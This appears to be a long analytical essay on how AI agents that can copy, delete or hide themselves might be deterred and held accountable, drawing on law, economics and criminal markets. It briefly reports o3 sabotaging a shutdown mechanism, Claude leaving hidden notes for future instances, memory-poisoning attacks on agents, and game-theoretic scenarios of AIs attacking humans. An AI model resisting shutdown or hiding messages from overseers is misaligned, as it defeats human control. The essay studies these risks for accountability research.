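There is a little evidence about what language models value. In 2025 Palisade Research tested whether models would resist a shutdown, and OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted did so more often when the prompt said the computer held their only copy and they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend their self-interest to their copies. But the words "never run again" alone might have the same effect on a model with no concern for copies.

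Hadfield and Koh mention a safety test in which Claude expected to lose its memory and tried to leave hidden notes for future instances. It seems to have been pursuing a goal that any copy can take up. But they also cite research that casts doubt on whether language models have stable preferences. These findings date from 2025 or earlier, so they may not hold for newer models.

Confinement normally also incapacitates an offender, because a prisoner cannot be elsewhere at the same time, but a program can be confined in one place and still run in another. Hu and colleagues point out that an operator who loses one instance can start the same configuration again in seconds, so confining or deleting that instance does not incapacitate the offender. Someone would have to stop every copy. A company that runs a model only on its own computers can do this, but it cannot recall a model that thousands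 of people have downloaded.

It's also unclear how long a copy's sentence should be. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *New in Draft: Strange Intelligence*, asks whether an AI person who runs at a hundredth of human speed would deserve a sentence a hundred times as long. To such a person, one year in prison would feel like less than four days.

### Can a language model have a reputation?

Hu and colleagues argue that reputation cannot work for agents built on language models, for four reasons:

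- An agent has replaceable parts. Its operator can change the model, instructions, memory or tools while the name and its ratings stay the same.
- Its character is easy to switch. In one study they cite, telling a model to play a particular role made its output up to six times as toxic.
- Its memory is detachable. The model itself does not change while it works, so any lesson from a penalty has to sit in stored text, which the operator can erase.
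- It is easy to copy. A rival can even build an imitation of a trusted agent and profit from the likeness.

They illustrate the problem of memory with a "virtual jail", in which someone writes into an agent's working text that it has served a sentence for misconduct. The agent may reply that it is sorry and will do better, but the lesson is lost when the operator clears the text. Outsiders can also interfere with an agent's memory. In one attack that Hu and colleagues describe, attackers planted false memories 98 per cent of the time just by sending the agent queries.

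Hu and colleagues compare rating an AI agent to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, in whom separate personalities take control at different times. Courts have never settled who should answer for what one personality does. They could hold each personality responsible for its own acts, treat the personalities as symptoms of an illness, or consider only which body committed the act. Hu and colleagues think AI agents are a harder case because they don't even have the one body. They conclude that people should constrain and monitor these agents as they work instead of relying on their reputations.

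The lack of memory matters less for deterrence than this argument suggests. A driver who has never paid a fine may still slow down near a speed camera, and an agent can likewise be deterred by a penalty it has never experienced if it learns of the penalty before it acts. The inequality in the first section requires only that the agent compare two futures and act on the difference, so the agent doesn't need to feel pain. Hu and colleagues say instead that a bad reputation has to hurt, and they cite research linking social exclusion to a brain region involved in pain.

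It is less certain whether current models do this. The notes made Yang and colleagues' merchants more honest, so a timely reminder may partly replace a lasting memory.

Copying can make a record more useful, because one copy's conduct is evidence about all the others. Suppose 1,000 copies with the same model, instructions and tools each complete ten similar deals a day. Customers who pool their records can learn from 10,000 deals in a day. A human trader making one deal a day would need 27 years to complete that many. If none of the deals ended in theft, the true rate of theft is probably below 3 in 10,000. This is weak evidence about much larger deals, where an agent has more to gain by stealing. But the record helps customers choose an agent even if no penalty would deter that agent.

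A more serious objection is that an agent's parts can be replaced. According to an index that Hu and colleagues cite, most AI agents in 2025 relied on three families of models and differed mainly in how their makers had set them up. A record of the model alone may therefore reveal little about a particular agent. Hu and colleagues suggest tying each agent's identity to its exact configuration and resetting its reputation whenever a part changes. If an operator updated an agent every month, the agent would become a newcomer each time and might again face the burdens placed on newcomers.

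Their case against reputation is strongest in an open market where anyone can enter and operators can change their agents without being noticed. They accept that RepuNet makes reputation work among simulated agents, but note that those agents have fixed identities and stable configurations, and that nobody tries to manipulate the system. A market that could enforce those conditions might still use reputation. They also overstate one result when they say that cooperation collapses if new names are free, because in Friedman and Resnick's model, dues from newcomers preserve most of it.

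### Families of copies

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson tries to predict how a society of copies would handle trust. He assumes that people can scan a human brain and run it as software, which he calls an em (short for emulation). All the copies of one person form a clan.

Hanson expects ems to trust their clans more than we trust our families or identical twins. Clans would therefore raise money, negotiate with employers and bear legal liability as groups. He thinks most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive clans, each with a single name, such as John. A firm that hired a new John could judge him by how other Johns had behaved, and all the Johns could lose work if one cheated.

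"Spurs", copies that an em makes for a short task and then ends or retires, would do most of the work. A spur that will end within an hour has no future of its own to protect, but Hanson thinks ems would regard its end as a part of their lives they choose not to remember rather than a death. If so, a spur would still have a reason to protect its clan's reputation.

Hanson's clans resemble the medieval towns that were liable for their merchants' debts. Clans might work better than the towns did, because Hanson expects ems to be able to verify one another's identities, whereas people could falsely claim to belong to a town.

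Copies could also help courts work out what a suspect knew and intended. *Rules*, a chapter of Hanson's book, suggests that courts could use an archived copy of the suspect's mind from just before the crime. However, clans might be better than families at forming political coalitions, so courts would have to work harder to stay independent of them. Hanson warns that favouritism within clans would be a bigger problem than favouritism within families is today.

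These predictions come from economic theory and concern minds that start out human. An em would inherit the fears and loyalties of the person it was copied from, but a language model may have no comparable attachment to its copies.

A very loyal clan could also be hard to deter. Shulman imagines a war between a country of copied emulations who would willingly die for a shared aim and a country whose people care mainly about themselves. Either could destroy the other in a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill nine-tenths of the attacker's population. That threat would horrify the self-interested people, but the copies could soon replace their dead on new hardware built with the spoils of war, so for them the loss would be no worse than everyday deletion and replacement. They would have more to fear from a penalty that took away their means to rebuild.

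### Punishing copies that did nothing

A penalty on the whole type also falls on copies that did nothing wrong. Whether that is fair may depend on when they split from the offender.

Suppose a thief copies himself the day after a robbery, so that each resulting person remembers planning it. *Fission Theories of Original Guilt* (Effingham, 2022) uses "Successor Responsibility" for the assumption that people who result from such a split inherit responsibility for the original's actions. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* (2020) argues that theories of personal identity that rule out splitting cause serious problems for criminal punishment. For example, if neither successor counted as the thief, he could escape justice by copying himself.

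*Time slice agency and moral responsibility* (2015) argues that we would be responsible for most of our past actions even if each agent lasted only a few seconds. On that view, a copy is not excused from responsibility for actions that took place before it existed merely because it is a new agent.

If all the successors are guilty, a court must decide how much punishment each should get. Dividing a ten-year robbery sentence among 50 copies would leave each with about ten weeks, so criminals could shorten their sentences by copying themselves. Giving each copy the full ten years would prevent this, but the copies would serve 500 years in total for one robbery.

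Copies made before the crime have a better claim to innocence, because none of them chose to commit it. The blog Conscious Entities (2015) considers an argument for punishing them anyway. A robot called Crimbot commits a crime because its program leads it to do so in certain circumstances. Any robot with the same program would have done the same there, so the others are innocent only because they were never in that situation. The blog suggests that similar problems may arise for humans. A court that accepted the argument would have to punish people for crimes they would have committed if tempted. The shared program is a good reason to inspect the other robots, or to stop them before they do harm, but a weaker reason to blame them.

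In *Re: Forks, Duplicates, and Justice*, a message in an online discussion, Hanson (2001) suggests using deterrence to decide whether to punish an offender's copies. If the copies split so long ago that the original could not have foreseen and prevented the crime, a court should not punish the other copies. If the original could have prevented it, Hanson regards the question as open. The threat of punishing the other copies would then give an original a reason to take care before making them. Hanson was replying to Lee Corbin, who thought courts should consider punishing every copy if the crime came from beliefs or ideologies, but only the offender if it came from an impulse.

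Courts sometimes make an innocent person pay because they cannot tell two people apart. Arbel and colleagues cite a paternity case in Brazil in which a DNA test could not show which of two identical twins was the father, and neither twin would admit that he was. The court ordered both to pay child support. This made one of them pay for a child who was not his, but ordering neither to pay would have rewarded their silence.

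If AI agents have no experiences or interests, shutting down every copy may be no more unfair to them than a recall is to a faulty car model. In a survey of 3,559 people that Hu and colleagues cite, people wanted to punish AI systems but recognised that punishment would achieve neither deterrence nor retribution. Even if the copies cannot suffer, shutting out 50 of them because one cheated would hurt the customers who relied on the other 49.

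## What deters an agent that can be deleted, or that nobody can find?

A penalty on every copy deters only if someone can find the copies and the copies have something to lose. The expected penalty is the chance of getting caught times the size of the sanction. Hiding lowers the chance of getting caught, and deletion limits the sanction, because nobody can take more from an agent than it has left.

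Suppose an agent gains 10 by cheating and has a 1 in 100 chance of getting caught. To deter it, a sanction must make it lose more than 1,000. In Becker's model of penalties, a court could set the fine that high. But if the agent's whole future, including its money, is worth only 300 to it, it cannot lose more than 300, so its expected loss is at most 3. A court could deter it only by catching it more than one time in 30. If the operator plans to delete the agent tonight and the rest of its day is worth 5 to it, even certain detection will not deter it.

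Legal scholars have a term for each case: a "disappearing defendant" is hard to catch, and a "judgment-proof" one cannot pay. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan note that other writers have used the terms interchangeably and propose separating them. The difference matters because a larger fine can make up for a small chance of catching the offender, but it adds no deterrence once it exceeds what the offender has. Punishment also cannot deter further harm by an agent that already faces the maximum penalty. If stealing 10 coins and stealing 100 both lead to deletion, for example, the threat of deletion gives the agent no reason to steal only 10.

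### When the harm exceeds the offender's assets

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, considers someone with assets of $30,000 who might cause an accident that costs others $100,000. A court can take only the $30,000, so he acts as if the accident would cost no more than that. He may take up an activity that is too dangerous to be worthwhile, and he may do it carelessly.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man with only $30,000 to lose might cause an accident that does $100,000 of harm. Precautions would cost him $2,700 worth of effort and cut the chance of an accident from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. They would prevent $8,000 of expected harm, so he ought to take them. But they would reduce his own expected loss by only $2,400, which is less than they cost him, so he does not take them.

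This example assumes strict liability, which makes him pay for any accident he causes. Under a negligence rule, he pays only if he failed to take proper care. Taking precautions then frees him from the whole expected loss of $3,000, so he takes them. Shavell proves that the negligence rule keeps people careful at lower levels of wealth than strict liability does, although it also fails for people with very little wealth.

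People with few assets also have little reason to insure themselves. If the man with $30,000 bought full cover, seven-tenths of his premium would pay for losses he would never have to bear. A law can require him to buy it, and the premium then makes him consider all the harm he is likely to cause. But if the insurer cannot observe how careful he is, he may become more careless, because he no longer risks even his own $30,000.

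A law could instead require a minimum level of assets. Shavell's example is a chemical plant whose worst accident would cost millions but whose expected losses are about $100,000. A $2 million requirement would shut out firms that could easily pay for the expected harm.

Owners can also keep their assets low on purpose. Che and Spier introduce their study of this practice with New York City, where accidents involving taxis and hired cars rose by 41 per cent in the 1990s and many victims could not collect the damages they had won. One method is to split a fleet among many companies. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a man had shares in ten companies that each owned two cabs and carried only the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance on each cab. New York's highest court ruled that dividing the business this way was not enough to make him personally liable. An operator could protect his money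 the same way by running each AI agent through its own company with almost no assets.

### No future to protect

Someone with plenty of money may still cheat if nobody will sue him and his career is about to end. This is the last-period problem, which ruined the final season for the merchants described in the first section. An agent due for shutdown is in the same position, and anyone who knows the shutdown date has reason not to trust the agent.

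Tadelis (2002), in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, offers a solution for firms in which a retiring owner can sell the firm's name to a buyer who will pay for the extra income that a good name brings. Suppose customers will pay 10 more next year to a firm with a good record than to an unknown one. An owner who ruins the name loses 10 whether he stays, because customers will pay him less, or retires, because nobody will buy the name. Old and young owners therefore have the same reason to work hard, and Tadelis calls their incentives "ageless".

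In *What's in a Name?*, Tadelis (1999) models a market where customers do not notice when a firm's name changes hands, so bad sellers can buy good names. He proves that there is no equilibrium in which only good sellers buy them. If there were, customers would pay a large premium to any firm with a good name. Bad sellers would then want such names most, because they are less likely to earn one themselves.

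A thief might pay more for a name than an honest buyer would. In the earlier example from Gatta and colleagues, a name that brings in business v is worth 0.6v to an honest owner, but a cheat can steal 0.7v at once. Their model does not include the sale of names, so this comparison is an inference from their numbers.

Making sales public would warn customers, but Tadelis finds that it can also make the market for names collapse and bring back the last-period problem. Later models show that a public market for names can work if customers expect it to. Deb (2012), in *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names*, describes equilibria in which customers keep trusting a name after seeing it sold, and competent firms set themselves apart by buying such names. In *Observable Reputation Trading*, good new owners buy from good old ones and keep their most valuable customers.

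The owner of an AI agent registered under ERC-8004 can already sell the agent's ID number with its ratings attached, so the owner has a reason to keep the agent honest until its last day. The agent gets nothing from the sale, so the price affects its choices only if it cares about the owner's income or about whoever uses the number next.

### Companies that close to escape their debts

Owners have long been able to close a company and continue its business through a new one. A company owes its debts in its own name, so its owners can usually keep their own property if it fails. The Australian National Audit Office's *Addressing Illegal Phoenix Activity* defines this activity as creating a new company to continue the business of an existing company that its owners deliberately liquidated to avoid paying its debts. Ingham (2026), in *Insolvency Service puts phoenixing directors at top of new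 strategy*, reports an example from the head of the UK agency that investigates such cases. A small hotel dismisses its staff, shuts its company and reopens the next day under a new company that doesn't owe the old one's debts.

An owner can close a company, leaving its debts and bad record behind, and carry on under a clean name. This combines deletion with whitewashing. The National Audit Office's *Small businesses evading tax leave HMRC billions out of pocket* reports that the UK tax authority estimated it lost more than £500 million this way in 2022–23, or 15 per cent of its tax debt losses. Scottish Legal News' *Insolvency Service to use AI to identify rogue directors* gives a later estimate of about £800 million a year.

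Penalties have been rare. The UK banned 6,274 people from running companies between 2018–19 and 2023–24, but only seven of them specifically for this practice. Some of the others may also have done it but been banned on other grounds. The government has since funded a team of 50 investigators, and Ingham reports that the agency opened 146 investigations between April and September 2026.

Australia's audit office estimates the direct cost of illegal phoenix activity at A$2.85 billion to A$5.13 billion in 2015–16. The Australian Taxation Office's *About the Phoenix Taskforce* says its programme had returned A$1.44 billion to the community by June 2026. That is about half the lower estimate for that one year, although the estimate also covers losses to workers and other businesses.

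Australia now gives every director an identification number, so officials can trace one person through a series of companies. This works because the director is still around after a company closes, but a director can evade it by putting someone else's name on the documents. In August 2026 an English court jailed Peter Etherington, a magazine publisher who had run his business through other people while banned. An investigator said he had taken the same business through "one phoenix company after another".

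### Hiding among other suspects

The victim of a computer attack may not know who did it, or even that it happened. This uncertainty makes punishment less likely. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that it also makes each attacker's behaviour depend on what the other suspects do.

In their model, at most one of several possible attackers gets an opportunity to attack a defender. The defender then sees a clue, which may be misleading, and decides whether to retaliate. Her payoff from retaliating is y if she hits the culprit and y − 1 if she hits an innocent party. She therefore retaliates only if she thinks the probability that she has the right culprit is at least 1 − y. If y is 1/4, she must be at least 75 per cent sure.

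If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender will suspect him more after each attack and suspect the others less. The others are then less likely to be blamed, so they attack more often too. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was a plausible culprit because of its earlier attack on Sony Pictures.

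Better detection can weaken deterrence. In an example from Baliga and colleagues, Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are possible attackers, each equally likely to get an opportunity. Iran retaliates only if it is at least 75 per cent sure who attacked, and retaliation reduces an attacker's payoff by 1. An attack is worth 1 to Israel on 80 per cent of its opportunities and 1/2 on the rest, and worth 1 to Saudi Arabia on half of its opportunities and 1/4 on the rest. At first Iran misses a third of all attacks. It then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but those it would previously have missed look like Saudi attacks.

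| | Iran notices nothing | Clue points to Israel | Clue points to Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli attack, before the change | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Israeli attack, after the change | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Saudi attack, before and after | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Before the change, Israel faces retaliation for two-thirds of its attacks and Saudi Arabia for one-third, so each attacks only when the attack is worth 1. A clue that points to Israel is right 76 per cent of the time, which is just enough for Iran to act on it. After the change, deterrence breaks down step by step:

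1. A clue that points to Saudi Arabia is now right only 38 per cent of the time, because many of these attacks are Israeli. Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia.
2. Saudi Arabia no longer runs any risk, so it attacks at every opportunity.
3. More of the attacks that look Israeli are now Saudi. A clue that points to Israel is right only 62 per cent of the time, so Iran stops retaliating against Israel as well.
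4. Israel also attacks at every opportunity.

Better evidence can weaken deterrence even when there is only one suspect. Suppose American investigators learn that a piece of code appears in some North Korean attacks and nowhere else. If they find the code in a new attack, they are certain North Korea is responsible. But if they don't find it, they doubt North Korea's guilt more than they would have before, and are less willing to retaliate. With the numbers Baliga and colleagues choose for this case, the attacker goes from taking a quarter of its opportunities to attack to taking a third.

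Baliga and colleagues prove that attacks always become rarer if the defender has fewer false alarms, or detects more attacks without getting worse at identifying the attackers. She also does better if she can commit to a policy in advance. The best policy may include retaliating less when the source of an attack is especially unclear.

### Punishing the whole group

A victim who knows the offender's group, but not which member did it, can punish everyone in the group. After the Norman Conquest, English kings fined a whole district if someone killed a Norman there and the residents did not produce the killer. Officials presumed that a murdered stranger was Norman unless the residents could prove he was English. The fine gave the people most likely to know the killer a reason to hand him over, but it also fell on people who knew nothing about the killing. People who expect to suffer anyway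 for what others do, like the copies in the previous section, have less reason to behave well.

A victim may also blame the wrong group. In 1998 someone broke into American military computers while the United States was preparing for possible action against Iraq. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Retaliating against Iraq would have hurt people who had no influence over the teenagers. Punishing the same suspects every time also fails to deter other attackers. Wolitzky told MIT News that a country that retaliates against Russia and China after every cyberattack gives North Korea and Iran impunity.

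Group penalties can limit harm even when the members do not know one another. Wikipedia stops people from editing through Tor, a network that hides its users' internet addresses. Tor users cannot identify the vandals among them, so the ban cannot lead them to police each other, but it does keep the vandals out. It also blocks honest users who need to hide, such as people living under a hostile government.

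### Markets where nobody can find the sellers

Illegal online markets use the same network, and their customers trust sellers that neither they nor the police can usually find. Silk Road, the first large one, sold mostly drugs from 2011 until the FBI closed it in 2013. Buyers paid in bitcoin and could not sue a seller who cheated them. Nicolas Christin, a computer scientist, tracked the site for about six months in 2012. He estimated its sales at $1.2 million a month and found that 97.8 per cent of ratings were positive.

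Buyers usually paid into an escrow account that the market controlled, and the market released the money to the seller once the buyer confirmed delivery. Buyers then rated the seller. Sellers could sign messages with an encryption key, which let customers recognise them even on another site. Many markets also discouraged whitewashing by charging new sellers a fee or a deposit.

Positive ratings alone are weak evidence, because sellers can fake them and unhappy buyers may say nothing. What happens after a bad rating is more informative. V. Bhaskar, Robin Linacre and Stephen Machin (2019) studied more than 1.5 million online drug sales and found that few buyers left bad ratings, but sellers who received them sold less afterwards and were more likely to leave the market. Wojtek Przepiorka, Lukas Norbutas and Rense Corten (2017) found that Silk Road sellers with better ratings charged higher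 prices and sold more. Sellers therefore had a financial reason to keep a good reputation, although some of these differences may reflect better drugs or faster delivery rather than the ratings themselves.

A reputation system fails when a trusted seller or market can make more by stealing from its customers than by keeping its good name. In an exit scam, it takes as much of their money as it can and disappears. In April 2012 one of Silk Road's best-rated sellers, known as Tony76, persuaded buyers to release their payments before delivery, took a large number of orders and vanished.

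Market operators can steal far more, because they hold everyone's money in escrow. By rough estimates, operators took $12 million at Evolution in 2015, $11 million at Wall Street Market in 2019 and $30 million at Empire in 2020. Some later markets let buyers use escrow that paid out only if two of the three parties (buyer, seller and market) agreed. This stopped operators from taking the money on their own, but many customers found it too much trouble.

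Police pressure can make exit scams more tempting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a market earns $300,000 a month in commission and holds $5 million in escrow. If the operators see a 2 per cent chance each month that the police will close it, their future commission is worth $14.7 million and they gain more by staying honest. If the chance is 10 per cent, their future commission is worth $2.7 million and they gain more by stealing the escrow. Neither police closures nor exit scams have ended the trade. Bhaskar and colleagues found no sign that the loss of Silk Road or Evolution deterred buyers and sellers, who moved to new sites.

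### A known address or a lasting name

Where people choose whom to deal with, a lasting name deters cheating more than a known location does. Officials can usually find the director of a refounded company, but he can cheat again because new customers do not connect him with the old company. A seller on Silk Road had good reason to deliver even though nobody could find his address, because his next customers could see his ratings. Escrow was part of the reason sellers in the illegal markets delivered, but the seller Tony76 had ratings good enough that buyers gave up its protection.

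Being able to find an offender matters more when the victim has no choice about dealing with him. A hacker does not need the trust of the people he attacks, so a bad name does little to deter him. Finding the offender also matters more when he no longer wants to keep his name. The operators of Wall Street Market gave up their reputation when they took the funds held in escrow. Bad ratings could no longer hurt them, but German police arrested three of them within days.

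Reputation and the threat of arrest can also work against each other. In 2017 Dutch police secretly took over another market, Hansa, and ran it for about a month while they collected information on its users. Rolf van Wegberg and Thijmen Verburgh (2018) found that sellers who moved on from Hansa often changed their usernames or encryption keys, which meant leaving their ratings behind. If a seller keeps the same name from one market to the next, the police can follow him as easily as his customers can. A seller who fears arrest therefore has a reason to give up his name, along with the reputation that gave him a reason to deal honestly.

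## Who or what could be held to account instead?

Police can arrest a drug seller once they trace him, but if they trace a theft to an AI agent, they may find that its operator has already deleted it and neither ordered the theft nor knew of it. Several writers have therefore looked for something else to penalize. It must outlast any single copy of the agent and have something to lose.

| Proposal | What lasts | What it can lose |
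|---|---|---|
| Register each agent to a person or firm | The person or firm | Money, licences or liberty |
| Give the agents a company to run | The company | Money, computing power and the right to trade |
| Make new agents inherit a record | The line of related agents | Reputation and registration |
| Restrict agents in advance | The platform's rules | Nothing, since the aim is to stop the act itself |

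### The person or firm behind the agent

The simplest rule would require every agent that makes contracts to have a registered person or company who answers for everything it does. Hadfield and Koh discuss this as one of two routes to accountability. The other is to let courts hear cases against the agent itself. Copying an agent doesn't weaken a penalty on the registered person, because if one person has 50 copies registered to him, the fines for any of them come out of the same bank account.

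In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose identifiers for individual instances of an AI system, down to a single chat session. Each identifier would link to information such as who runs the system, its safety certificates and any incidents it has caused. A customer could check this information before a deal, and an investigator would know whom to question.

The idea resembles the tail number on an aircraft. Hu and colleagues object that changes to an aircraft leave physical traces and require a new inspection, while an operator can change an agent's model without anyone noticing. This is a serious problem for a customer who relies on the agent's past record, but less serious for a victim seeking damages, who needs to know who must pay, not which model was running.

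Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, try to detect such changes. They would register a fingerprint of the agent's model, compare the agent's behaviour with its record, and tie its authority to a named human for a limited time. But an operator planning one large theft could choose a new model that behaves like the old one until the theft.

The main objection to this approach is that people can't foresee or control everything their agents do. Hadfield and Koh point out that few laws hold anyone liable for harm they could neither foresee nor avoid. They add that a principal is normally responsible only for acts within the authority the agent had or appeared to have. An instruction like "go make $1 million" leaves almost every decision to the agent.

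Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, reply that courts ask whether someone could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. Agents have already exceeded their instructions and done things that nobody could undo, so anyone who uses one should know this might happen again. Blycha and colleagues are promoting their own registration system, but their legal argument doesn't depend on it. They also cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's claim that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

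Making the human pay for harm an agent causes can deter him from using the agent at all. Arbel and colleagues overlook this when they argue that making him pay deters nothing if he could not practicably have prevented the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a year an agent earns its owner 500 and has a 1 per cent chance of causing 100,000 of harm, whatever precautions he takes. Its expected harm is 1,000, more than it earns, so he should not use it. He will keep using it if he must pay only when he was careless, but not if he must pay for all the harm it causes.

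This works only if he has the money to pay. A law could again require insurance, but Hu and colleagues note that insurers do not yet have methods to price the risk.

Operators can also put someone else's name on the registration form, a problem Australia found with company directors. An unregistered agent can still deal with anyone who doesn't check. Some agents may also end up with no principal. Hu and colleagues expect longer chains of delegation, in which the person who takes the blame has little control, and then agents that support themselves. They say some agents on blockchains already control their own money.

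### A company run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues propose the A-corp, a company that people would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

The A-corp acts only through a digital certificate. When it is founded, an AI manager receives a secret key, and whatever the manager signs with it counts as the company's act. The manager can also issue tokens with narrower powers, so that one helper may inspect a network's settings and another may spend up to $100. A public register holds the information needed to check these signatures, and a bank could check one in a fraction of a second, much as a browser checks that a website is genuine.

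If 18 copies of Claude all use the same A-corp's key and tokens, they all put its assets at risk, so a court would not have to decide whether they are one agent or 18. The company cannot escape liability by saying that a helper exceeded its orders, because the law does not treat the helper as a separate party.

Arbel and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce an agent with stable goals, even if nobody knows what the AIs inside it want:

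1. An AI needs resources, above all computing power, whatever its goals.
2. The A-corp holds those resources, and anyone with its key can spend them.
3. The manager therefore has a reason to give wide powers only to AIs that share its goals, and to give others narrow powers and watch them.
4. Managers who misjudge this lose the company's assets, and their A-corps fail. The A-corps that survive are those whose members work towards the same goals.

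Such a company would respond to fines because a fine would leave it with less to spend on its goals.

The third step is plausible when the manager can limit what it risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an A-corp has 1,000 coins. A helper with the master key would add 100 if it shared the manager's goals and would take all 1,000 if it didn't. The manager should hand over the key only if the chance of betrayal is below 1 in 11. If the helper instead gets a token that limits the loss to 50, and would add 40 if it shared the manager's goals, a chance of up to 4 in 9 is acceptable.

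But the manager must be able to estimate those chances. An exact copy probably shares the manager's goals, unless each copy wants to be the one that achieves them. Arbel and colleagues are unsure whether two copies of Claude would cooperate if one were told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. The manager's goals must also last long enough for it to care about the company's future. Research on language models has not established that their goals last that long.

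It's also unclear whose money a fine would take. The human owner can withdraw the profits or close the company, as Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. A fine then falls mainly on the owner, and the AIs lose only the money the owner would have let them use. Arbel and colleagues suggest that an owner might let productive AIs spend some of the company's money on their own goals, as a kind of salary. If owners don't do this, an AI could have little money to lose.

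The selection step removes companies that run out of money, which may not be the ones that do the most harm. An A-corp that cheats customers without getting caught will survive. So will one that regularly pays out its profits before its victims can sue, unless courts recover the money. Selection also works only when companies fail, and strangers may bear the losses from each failure.

The survivors also need not serve people well. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. If nobody can perfectly distinguish normal machines from those that multiply faster, the faster ones take over and human consumption falls to zero. Unlike these machines, A-corps have human owners, but the model shows that competition alone does not keep production directed at what people want.

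If an A-corp caused harm, compensation would come first from its own assets. Its owners would lose no more than they had invested unless a court set this limit aside, for example because the company had too little money or existed to hide a fraud. An owner could divide a business among many companies, as the taxi owner did in *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, and A-corps would be easier to multiply than taxi firms. Arbel and colleagues want courts to be stricter with A-corps and would consider unlimited liability if necessary. Customers could refuse to deal with a company that had few assets, but a pedestrian hit by its delivery van would not have had that choice.

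Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration would not be enough, partly because some customers would prefer not to ask who they were dealing with. They would eventually require AIs to register before taking significant actions and require businesses to check. A copy that escaped from an A-corp would then have trouble buying computing power, but it might not need to buy any. Blycha and colleagues cite October 2026 research from Anthropic suggesting that AI models may be able to copy themselves and run without a data centre.

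The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki argued in 2018 that the law should ban companies run by algorithms, because they would mostly be useful to criminals. Such companies could also move to the countries with the weakest rules. Arbel and colleagues reply that a large country could require registration for access to its market and computing power. This requirement would probably reach most commercial agents, but agents built for crime need legal markets less.

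Arbel and colleagues compare the privacy of an A-corp to that of a payment card. A shop sees that the card is valid, but only the bank knows whose it is unless an investigator asks. But they also want owners to disclose their names when they found an A-corp, and any change of owner to go on a public record. If the whole register is public, a shop could look up the owner. Even if the owners' names are kept private, shops could combine their records of what a particular A-corp had bought. The personhood credentials described earlier avoid this by giving a person a different pseudonym on each website.

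### Rights as a reason to keep the peace

Two of the three people who proposed the A-corp, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, had earlier argued for giving AIs economic rights of their own. Their *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) concerns AIs that can make long-term plans and have goals people don't share. Humans might shut such AIs down or retrain them, and the AIs might try to disempower humans first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma. These invented payoffs show the structure, with the humans' payoff first:

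| | AIs keep the peace | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 30, 30 | 0, 50 |
| **Humans attack** | 50, 0 | 10, 10 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Now suppose that AIs can own property, make contracts and sue, so that trade brings each side 5 a year while peace lasts. If δ is 0.9, this trade is worth 50, and peace is worth 80 to each side. A side that expects the other to keep the peace then does better by keeping it too, because attacking would bring only 50. With these numbers, it should keep the peace if it thinks there is at least a one-in-four chance that the other side will.

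Salib and Goldstein think that giving AIs only a right not to suffer needless harm would have little effect, because it gives neither side a growing stake in peace. Property rights create that stake only if AIs trust people to respect them. AIs are in a position like that of foreign merchants in a medieval port, because a government that can shut them down might also confiscate what they have earned.

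The argument also depends on the balance of power. A successful attack ends the game, so nobody is left to punish the attacker. If AIs could gain 100 by attacking in the example above, trade worth 50 would no longer deter them. AIs may also gain little from trading with people if they can do almost any job better. So the case for economic rights is strongest while AIs still need something people control.

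Other critics worry about what happens if peace holds. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and markets serve people partly because they depend on people's work, and that this could change as AIs replace human workers. In response to a version of this objection, Arbel and colleagues say that voters could tax A-corps and share out the money. That assumes governments would still listen to voters once most government revenue came from AI companies, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

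An older objection is that people would use an AI's legal status to avoid their own debts. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made this argument in 2017, the year the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving advanced robots the status of "electronic persons". More than 150 experts opposed the idea in a 2018 open letter, and the Commission did not pursue it.

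### Arresting an agent, or its descendants

If an agent has no owner, a court may have to act against the agent directly. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* draws on shipping law as a model. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind several companies, so courts can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the victim. The paper describes a hypothetical AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it caused harm, a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software.

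Other copies of the software could keep running, so seizing the money would work better, as long as the copies have not already moved it. The paper therefore says each agent needs a stable "address", such as an official registration or a cryptographic identifier, where others can reach it and hold it to its obligations.

The paper's proposal for new agents is meant to make copying less useful as a way to escape a bad record. A new agent would inherit the collective reputation of its line, so the copies and successors of an agent that cheated would start with its bad record instead of a clean one. A new agent could also be put on probation or lose its registration.

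However, someone must know which agents descend from which. Operators will declare the descendants of an agent with a good record, but if an agent has cheated, its operator will register the next copy as a new agent. The merchants of Leicester did much the same when they denied that Thomas Coventry belonged to their town. If ancestry can't be checked, every agent without a proven good lineage must therefore be put on probation, which amounts to the dues imposed on newcomers in Friedman and Resnick's model.

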